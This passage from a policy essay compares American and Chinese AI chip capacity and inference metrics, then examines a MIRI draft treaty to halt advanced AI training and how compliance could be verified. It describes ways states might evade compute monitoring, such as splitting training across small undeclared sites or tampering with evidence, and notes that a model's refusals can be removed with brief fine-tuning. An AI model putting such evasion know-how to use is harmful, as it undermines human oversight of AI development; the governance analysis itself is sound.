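Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 104,000 H100-equivalents when its fourth building opens and 141,000 in early 2028, when Huawei should finish a fifth for its newer Ascend 950 chips. One unconfirmed report suggests that the campus could eventually have 50 buildings. American companies are spending on a much larger scale. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

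### Why processing speed misstates inference capacity

The H100-equivalents in these estimates compare only arithmetic. The 910C does better on memory and bandwidth, which often limit inference.

| Measure | One 910C relative to an H100 | Horinger's 105,000 910Cs, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 80,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.97 | 102,000 |
| Memory capacity | 1.6 | 168,000 |

Hyperstack ran one copy of Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, which have a total of 2,560 gigabytes of memory. Twenty 910Cs have the same amount, so Horinger has enough memory for about 5,250 copies. Dividing its 81,000 H100-equivalents by 32 gives only about 2,500. However, each copy would run more slowly on 20 910Cs than on 32 H100s, so neither number fully measures the site's capacity.

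Memory matters even more for agents because they keep long working records. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a system can run out of memory while its arithmetic units and bandwidth still have spare capacity. The links between chips are the next bottleneck.

Epoch AI published its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to take account of this. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains that the index adds memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison of processing speed. It measures each chip's capacity for agent work in units of Nvidia's GB300. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on this measure, although it is only 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia chips of the same generation each have about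 1.9 times the capacity when they are connected in groups of 72 instead of eight.

A rough calculation with Kimi K3, whose files take up 1,561 gigabytes, shows where some of this advantage comes from.

| Hardware for one copy of K3 | Total memory (gigabytes) | Memory left for conversations, per chip (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s in four servers | 2,560 | 31 |
| 8 B300s in one server | 2,304 | 93 |
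| 72 GB300s in one rack | 20,736 | 266 |

A GB300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100. But because all 72 chips in the rack can share one copy of the weights, each has more than eight times as much memory left for users' conversations, so it can serve more users each time it reads the weights. Sharing the weights works only if the links between the chips are fast, because the chips have to exchange results for every token.

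Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports test results of 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41 to one. That exceeds Epoch AI's ratio, even though the H200 has more memory than the H100. Nvidia promoted these results, and the size of the advantage depends on how fast each agent has to run.

Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, gave each user about 161 tokens a second when handling five requests at once. With 1,536 requests, its total output was about 60 times higher, but each user got only 32 tokens a second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. The same hardware can therefore run many more agents overnight than it can serve customers who need fast replies.

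Software and storage also affect output. WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud company, tested eight B300 chips on recorded coding sessions in eight-hour runs. The chips produced 3.7 times as many tokens when they could retrieve earlier work from shared flash storage. Without it, 60% of prompt processing was spent on material the system had already processed. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so other operators may gain less.

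By combining the index with data on chip sales, Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, arrived at the 4.6-fold growth in the world's capacity for agent work, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing. The average unit of computing power can therefore do about

4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8

times as much agent work as a year earlier. Countries that buy the newest chips are pulling ahead faster than a comparison of processing speed suggests.

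Horinger is harder to place on this scale. Huawei connects its chips in groups of 384, which should help with agent work, but its software is much less mature than Nvidia's and uses the hardware less efficiently.

### American and Chinese totals

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, probably only 12 to 16 million were in use, because new chips take months to install. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* attributes about 16 million of the total to the main American cloud companies. China had about two million, judging by Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up a third of its computing power.

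| Owner | H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main American cloud companies | 16 million | 80% |
| Chinese owners | about 2 million | 10% |
| All others, including smaller American owners | about 2 million | 10% |

Chinese companies can use more computing capacity than they own, because they also rent chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the rented amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and says the true figure is unknown because the cloud companies do not publish it. Renting adds a third to China's capacity at the low estimate and more than quintuples it at the high one. In the high case, American restrictions on renting would threaten most of the capacity Chinese companies use.

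Chinese developers themselves describe a large gap, and Liang Wenfeng put the figure at 5%. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, called the scale of computing China's most significant disadvantage at a summit hosted by Tsinghua University. Both men have an interest in getting more chips, but their remarks agree with the outside estimates.

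New production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so its total is equivalent to 23 million H100s and Huawei's to 880,000. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) describes this as roughly a 25-fold difference. Another American supplier, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the year.

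Other estimates of Huawei's output are similar. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts it at 805,000 chips for 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 800,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts Huawei's computing output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

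Huawei's most urgent problem is its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its breakdown of this year's production shows that Huawei could make few chips with Chinese HBM alone.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
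|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Huawei designed the 950 series around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 950PR processes prompts, which takes mostly arithmetic, and reads only 1,600 gigabytes a second from memory, half as much as the older 910C. The 950DT reads 4,000 gigabytes a second and is better suited to writing answers. This split lets Huawei save its HBM for writing answers, which needs it most.

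Chinese supply is growing fast. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to reach 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculated what this would do to Nvidia's lead if Huawei had only Chinese HBM. It multiplied Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM by its advantage in the computing power that each gigabyte supports:

200 ≈ 73 × 2.7 in 2026, and 100 ≈ 11 × 9 in 2028.

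The memory shortage therefore eases a great deal by 2028, but Nvidia's faster chips cancel most of the benefit. Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth is smaller than its lead in arithmetic, at 71-fold in 2026 and 32-fold in 2028. Bandwidth may be the better guide to the capacity to run models, though it leaves out software and the links between chips.

Smuggled HBM would raise Huawei's output, but not to Nvidia's level. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply it, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's expected output that year. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese HBM production would be 18 times as high as at the end of 2026, and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

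A second limit on Chinese manufacturing is that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI expects SMIC's transistors to stay about half as dense as TSMC's through 2030.

### What three million H200s would add

Imports could increase China's computing capacity much faster than Chinese factories could. McGuire estimated that three million of Nvidia's H200s would exceed what China's industry could produce until 2028 or 2029. If each counts as one H100-equivalent, they would raise China's total from about two million to five million and equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate.

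Three million H200s would add even more to inference capacity because each has 4,800 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which gives them as much in total as 4.4 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship the equivalent of only 2.8 million in 2028 if it relies on Chinese HBM. The US government now considers H200 exports case by case, so its decisions over the next two years could matter more to China's capacity than the growth of Chinese memory production.

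The think tank IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 exports to China would cut America's advantage in computing power to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold. The result depends on how many chips China buys and how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic, which newer Nvidia chips do much faster than the H200. IFP adds that H200s draw on the same supply of memory and packaging as newer chips. If those remain scarce, making chips for China would leave fewer for the United States and its allies.

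### Evidence that China has more capacity

The most striking counterexample is a data centre belonging to Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. In July 2026 James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reported that the company had finished a one-gigawatt site stocked entirely with Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. At Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, a full gigawatt would support

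81,000 × 1,000 ÷ 170 ≈ 476,000 H100-equivalents,

or more than half of Huawei's production for 2026. It would be almost six times the size of Horinger, yet it is not one of the two comparable sites that Epoch AI found. Epoch AI may have missed it, but most of the site may also still be empty. The report mentions several clusters of 10,000 chips, each of which would be worth about 7,600 H100s if it used 910Cs.

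Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculated that its 384-chip system had almost twice the processing speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the bandwidth. This helps anyone who needs one very large system, but it doesn't increase China's total computing capacity, because the system uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's and Huawei's chips are scarce.

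Huawei next plans groups of 8,192 chips, but a chip in such a group cannot exchange data with every other chip at full speed. These groups may suit mixture-of-experts models fairly well, since engineers can spread the experts over many chips and the messages between chips are small. Huawei has not published the measurements that outsiders would need to judge the groups' performance.

Developers can also adapt their models to Chinese hardware. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk, which is weak evidence, describes Chinese developers redesigning models around the bandwidth of Huawei's chips. This makes sense because a model that reads fewer bytes per token runs faster on the same chip. But once a developer publishes such a model, people with American chips can benefit from the same speedup.

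Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. Running models is easier for Huawei's chips than training them, so even DeepSeek's failure is compatible with their widespread use for inference.

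China has an advantage in electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* found that Huawei's 384-chip system needs 2.3 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's, but a country with plenty of power can tolerate that. Even at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, running Horinger's 170 megawatts of equipment for a year would cost about $150 million, little more than 2% of what the site cost to build. But cheap power cannot make up for missing chips. China's electricity advantage would matter more if the country solved its manufacturing problems while American companies ran short of power. A participant in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks this prospect gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030.

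All these comparisons rest on incomplete information. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ 15-fold. Several of the largest owners are not listed on any stock exchange, and most of the records are in Chinese. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless sellers identify their customers. China could well have twice the two million H100-equivalents estimated here, but even then it would have only about a quarter of what the main American cloud companies own.

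### Capacity outside the two countries

The rest of the world owns at most about a tenth of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, because the remaining two million H100-equivalents include chips owned by smaller American companies.

More of the hardware is physically in other countries. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2026 the power capacity of all data centres, including those without AI chips, will be 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. The rest of Asia and the Pacific will have about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together about 14, and Latin America about 2. About 28% of the total will be outside the United States and China. American cloud companies own part of that 28%, so a host government may have legal authority over a building without deciding who uses the chips inside.

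Other countries cannot yet buy Huawei's AI chips instead of American ones. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that the company had put its overseas sales on hold. A government that wants to run open models at scale must therefore buy or rent American chips.

Two million H100s could still hold about 62,500 copies of Kimi K3, at 32 chips per copy. That is plenty for hospitals, ministries and security teams that need a few copies of their own, but the chips are spread over many countries, most of which have only a small share.

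## A draft treaty and the monitoring of inference

American export controls restrict other countries' access to chips but leave American developers free to train whatever they like. A treaty could bind both the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty article by article. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would lead to human extinction. Their treaty would therefore halt the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

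### What the draft would ban

The draft treats training runs differently according to how much computation they use.

| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | no restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
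| Further training of an existing model, more than 10^23 FLOP | banned |

These limits are very low. Leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the ban. Even gpt-oss-120b, which is below the European Union's threshold, would be several times over it. A model with 32 billion parameters, small enough for a gaming card, would reach the ban after

10^24 ÷ (6 × 32 billion) ≈ 5.2 trillion tokens.

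Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

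Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each would have a veto. Any party could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed unanimously. This weakens the inspections because either power could block one on its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion, however, and both countries would keep using their own spies and satellites.

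The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to

16 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 0.6 H100s

after three years to give the same protection. The draft would therefore restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training outside monitored sites and on faster AI chips. Governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues put the number of researchers at top AI companies at around 5,000, which makes this conceivable, but millions of people have basic AI skills. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

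Parties would refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to states outside the treaty. A party could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters. If any state still tried to build superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb its hardware. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. These threats might deter a small country, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and the most chips to cheat with.

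### Models that are already public

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, so the draft limits only how much further anyone may train them. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so the limit would allow further training on about

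10^23 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 billion tokens.

That might prevent a large upgrade like the one from K3 to K3.1 Pro, depending on how much computation Moonshot used. It would not stop anyone from removing a model's refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough to do this.

People could also improve old models' performance with better prompts and tools, and the draft treaty does not count this as training. Scher and colleagues want the treaty's technical staff to watch for such improvements, since a new technique could make an old model much better at something dangerous.

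The training ban would still change how AI spreads. At present, an open model matches each closed one after some months. Under the ban, nobody could train a new open model to match GPT-6.2 Astra, so its abilities would stay with OpenAI unless someone stole or published the weights. The treaty would therefore do much more to control the next dangerous model than the ones people have already downloaded.

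### Why training is easier to watch

A large training run takes many chips working together for a long time. At half its full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. The time a run takes is

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second for each chip).

Training a model with 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about 10^7 seconds, or almost four months. The chips alone would draw 70 megawatts. Satellites can detect the power lines and cooling equipment for such a site, and construction workers, suppliers and technicians would know about it. Sixteen H100s would take about two years just to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

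Inference doesn't need as much time or as much hardware in one place as training does. One chip can answer a question in seconds, and a thousand copies of a model can run in a thousand places without exchanging any data. Inspectors can stop a training run by finding one large site, but if a single copy of a model is dangerous, they have to find every copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify this as the main difficulty in monitoring inference. They suggest keeping the weights inside a very secure, closely monitored data centre. That could work for a closed model, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

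Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor inference. AI companies already check for customers trying to make biological weapons, but nobody knows how much those checks miss. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will get harder as models improve and might become impossible, which is one reason they want to stop training early. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, a treaty would have to control inference as well, with more intrusive inspections.

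That point may be closer now than when they wrote the draft. They based it on the models of August 2025, which did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did up to October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably comes from AI helping with the research. If so, monitoring under a treaty signed now would need to cover what AI agents at declared sites are working on, as well as whether anyone is training a new model.

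### How many chips a size limit would miss

Most AI chips are in a small number of large data centres, so a limit on undeclared sites would cover most of the world's computing power. But the remainder could still run many copies of a model. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Suppose that 1% of them were at sites with no more than 16 each. Then

20,000,000 × 0.01 = 200,000 H100s

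would remain outside the declared sites, in at least 200,000 ÷ 16 = 12,500 places. That is more than twice the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

| Model | H100s per copy | Copies at one undeclared site | Copies at all 12,500 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 16 | 200,000 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3 | 5 | 62,500 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold K3's files. The draft's limit would therefore cover K3, unless someone shrank the model further, but it would miss much smaller models that can still help an attacker.

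If inspectors found and supervised 99% of these small sites, the gap in coverage would be nearly harmless for frontier training but serious for inference. The other 125 sites would have 2,000 chips between them. Even if all these chips worked together perfectly, they would need about 16 years to train a model with 10^27 FLOP, but they could run 2,000 copies of gpt-oss-120b immediately.

The 1% is only an assumption, and the true share could be much lower. A government could also hide chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that finding sites with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. The draft gives countries 120 days to declare everything, but its timetable allows until the second year to find the smallest groups of chips that must be declared.

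Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to fall to eight H100s. A site of that size could still hold eight copies of gpt-oss-120b or two of GLM-5.3 Flash. Inspectors would have to register individual chips to find every copy of such models, and for the smallest models they would have to search people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

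### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they also have to know what the chips are doing. Chips exchange far more data in training than in inference, so inspectors could fit slow cables between small groups of chips. Each group could then run a model, but the groups could not train a large one together. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and inspectors would not have to see any code. But it cannot distinguish harmful inference from harmless inference, because a model uses the cables in much the same way whether it is repairing a hospital's software or attacking it.

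Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check compliance that could back each other up:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Governments could start using the last three methods with little preparation, though success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. States could probably evade the three technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. This spares small users from surveillance, but inspectors would never notice a criminal group running a model on three H100s.

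The technical methods may not be ready for years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty of them and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least developed. A meter inside the chip that counts its operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, by one estimate, and another four years to become widespread. Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but only where the owner cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the training.

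In a second review, in September 2026, Ansari examined twenty methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. At least one major provider already uses the basic technology for fifteen of them, though it is not necessarily reliable enough for a treaty. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state controls the servers, so it can lie about which model they are running or tamper with the evidence.

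A second expert rated seven of the methods and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari did, so the individual ratings are somewhat uncertain. The ratings apply to large commercial providers, and Ansari acknowledges that the methods are less effective when people run open models on their own hardware. But a company that hosts a fine-tuned model can still check its customers and their requests.

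These methods are therefore better suited to a government supervising companies in its own country than to rival states checking each other. Even within one country, inspectors may have to examine millions of people's private questions to monitor inference, whereas monitoring a training run requires them to know about only one project.

### Training spread over many small sites

A developer might also try to hide training by dividing it among sites that are each below the limit. Until recently this seemed impractical, because the chips would have to exchange too much data over ordinary internet connections. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) built a simulator to test whether newer methods make this practical. Rahman also works at MIRI, so the study is partly a test of the institute's own proposal.

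The simulator's results suggest that a developer could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP with less than $2 million of hardware at undeclared sites. Reaching the European Union's threshold of 10^25 would take about $31 million, and reaching 10^26 about $3.8 billion. The cost rises steeply because training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. The resulting model would also be worse than one trained with the same computation in a single data centre.

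The lowest figure is the most reliable because the largest published run of this kind used about half the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The estimates for larger runs extrapolate much further, and Rahman says the exact values are very uncertain above 10^26. A hidden run at today's frontier, around 10^27, would be even harder to carry out. The treaty would therefore have more trouble enforcing its own low limit than stopping a secret project to match the leading models.

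Rahman also rated six possible countermeasures.

| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips that can prove their location | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Limit on memory at undeclared sites | medium | medium | low |
| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low |
| Caps on internet speed | high | low | extreme |
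| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. A register helps because dividing the work among many sites takes more chips in total. Whistleblowers are more likely because every extra site needs staff who could report it. The limit on memory, which the draft treaty now includes, would force a developer to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Even so, Rahman rates no measure highly effective against a state, and chips already in use cannot prove their location.

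### Chips and nuclear material

Scher and colleagues model much of their draft on nuclear treaties. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The draft offers a similar bargain, in which countries may use AI chips as long as inspectors can check that they are not training banned models.

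Chips resemble nuclear material in some useful ways. Few companies can make them, large projects need a lot of them, and inspectors can count them. Unlike plutonium, which lasts for millennia, chips become obsolete within a few years, so a country cut off from new ones would fall behind fairly quickly.

But every new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, while a developer can train a model once and then copy it without limit. As Toner pointed out, the computation needed for a given AI ability also keeps falling, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but they cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it is running a translation service or an attack.

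Ansari's review of hardware argues that chips do not need perfect protection against tampering. As with the IAEA's seals, it is enough that inspectors can detect it. This makes the engineering easier, and it works when other states have time to respond before the violation does much harm. A secret training run might give them weeks or months, but inference may do its harm before an inspector returns to check the seal.

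The NPT has also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving the treaty. Scher and colleagues think that one such failure with superintelligence would be a catastrophe. But a treaty that kept ordinary hacking models from most criminals would be worth having even if a few criminals still obtained them.

### The objection about unequal access

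Restrictions on AI could lock in some countries' existing advantage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a study that found public cloud regions, or clusters of data centres that sell computing to anyone, in only 39 countries. The United States and China together had 49 regions with AI chips, and the rest of the world had 52. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that countries without such hardware would depend more on foreign companies if there were no new open models to download.

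The draft treaty would reinforce this inequality. The United States and China could amend it without any other country's consent. Their companies would keep the best closed models, while a country such as South Korea would have to stop trying to catch up.

Defenders of the draft can reply that the ban binds the United States and China too, whereas the NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as one of the treaty's drawbacks. Other countries could keep using existing models, build specialised AI for medicine or science, and obtain chips as a benefit of joining. Most of them could not have trained a frontier model anyway. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, poorer countries have as much to lose from it as anyone. This is a good reply to the objection about training but a weaker one to the objection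 about power, because most countries would have no vote on how long the halt lasted.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes a different bargain, in which countries may download models freely but must run them on chips that can prove compliance with agreed rules. Development banks could pay for early projects in hospitals and schools, and regional bodies such as the African Union could check compliance so that rich countries would not control the process. This would share access more fairly, but it depends on chips that manufacturers do not yet make. Older chips without the new features would stay in use for years and could run the smaller models.

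### The Manchester Compact and the US–China talks

Governments are discussing much more modest agreements. On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants to agree international principles before introducing a British AI bill.

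The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes the United States, China and many of the countries that depend on them. Disclosure and independent checks could work without an inventory of the world's chips, since the main developers are well known. If companies had to report incidents promptly, defenders everywhere would learn sooner what the newest models can do. But the compact would have little effect on someone running a downloaded model in private, and principles alone would not let the United States and China check on each other.

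The United States and China have made some progress. In 2024 they agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI. But their dispute over distillation continues, and the American accusations against six Chinese companies came in the same month as the dialogue.

Scher and colleagues suggest building up to a treaty in stages. The two governments would first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks and hospitals, and would begin tracking chips. Later they would exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits only after these steps. The present dialogue has at best begun this process.

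One of their suggestions for immediate action is that the United States and China agree on common tests of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, and on standards for publishing model weights. Neither government would have to admit inspectors to its data centres, because each could test its own companies' models before release and the other could test the published weights afterwards. Some Chinese legal scholars already want to stop the publication of models that fail such a test.

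## When rivalry between states outweighs the spread of AI

Measures that slow the spread of AI do little about a race between the United States and China, and some of them make it worse. Whether the race or the spread is the larger danger depends on what people would use the AI for. Five conditions matter most: how many copies of a model that use requires, how much computing power each copy needs, how fast the best models are improving, whether developers release them, and whether defenders can prepare before others catch up.

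### One copy or millions

Some harms require only one copy of a model. GLM-5.3 wrote working Firefox exploits for about $1,000 each, and someone seeking advice on making a known pathogen might need only a few long conversations. More copies add little in either case, so the danger depends mainly on how many people have a capable model.

States gain most from AI when they run many copies of it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who estimates that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run "millions" of copies of it. A government could use that many for software, weapons design and intelligence reports in every department, while fifty copies might be enough for one office.

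Many uses of AI fall between those that need one copy of a model and those that need many. A ransomware gang needs one copy to break into a hospital but many to attack thousands of hospitals at once. Defenders usually need more copies than attackers, because they have to protect every hospital while an attacker can choose the weakest. Counting copies alone therefore understates the danger from small groups.

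### How much computing each task takes

Developers can improve a model's answers by training it longer or by letting it compute for longer on each question. Ord cites research suggesting that 10 times more inference on a task can help as much as 3 to 10 times more training, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

If one of two equally capable models needs 100 times more inference per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks with it. Anyone who downloads or steals its weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which is now the larger expense. Ord concludes that heavier inference would make weights, whether published or secret, somewhat less important and access to hardware more important.

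A hypothetical example shows the effect. A state has enough capacity to run 1,000,000 copies of a model, and a small group has enough for 50. If each copy comes to need 100 times more capacity, the numbers fall to

1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 copies and 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 copies.

The state still has 20,000 times as much capacity as the group, but the group can no longer run even one copy at full speed. How much this matters depends on the size of the task. Suppose one copy at full speed finishes a task in an hour, and the group's machines can hold the model but run it at half speed.

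| Job | State, before and after | Small group, before | Small group, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 10,000 tasks | 1 hour | 8 days | 2.3 years |

The group can no longer do anything on a large scale, but it can still do one task in an afternoon. Ord therefore makes an exception to the argument for people who want only a few results, such as the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon, because they can spend heavily on each one. Heavier use of inference even makes this kind of misuse easier, because it raises weaker models to a dangerous level. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference. MIRI's draft treaty would still allow models trained with 10^24 FLOP.

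Extra inference helps most on problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, and on work that takes people a long time. Hacking fits this description better than biology, where checking an answer can take weeks in a laboratory. Hacking is also still cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British institute's hardest test network for a median of $168, and many criminal groups could afford even 100 times that price.

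Falling prices also weaken the protection over time. If the cost of a given ability keeps falling 5- to 10-fold a year, a hundredfold increase in inference would exclude small groups for only two to three years.

Ord's conclusion would not hold if developers did most of the extra inference during training. A developer can let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat the process. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It reached a rating of 5,185, far above any human player, when it searched through possible moves, and still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional, without the search. Training had therefore put some of the benefit of the search into the weights, which a thief could steal. When Ord wrote, no company was known to have made the method work for language models.

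Ord expects chip export controls to become less effective at containing AI, because many small sites can supply inference. In *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider argued instead that the case for controls gets stronger, because a country needs far more chips to benefit from models that think for minutes or hours. Lennart Heim, then at the think tank RAND, agreed. Both views can be right, because controls may limit how much AI a rival country uses without preventing a small group from using it.

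### How fast the best models improve

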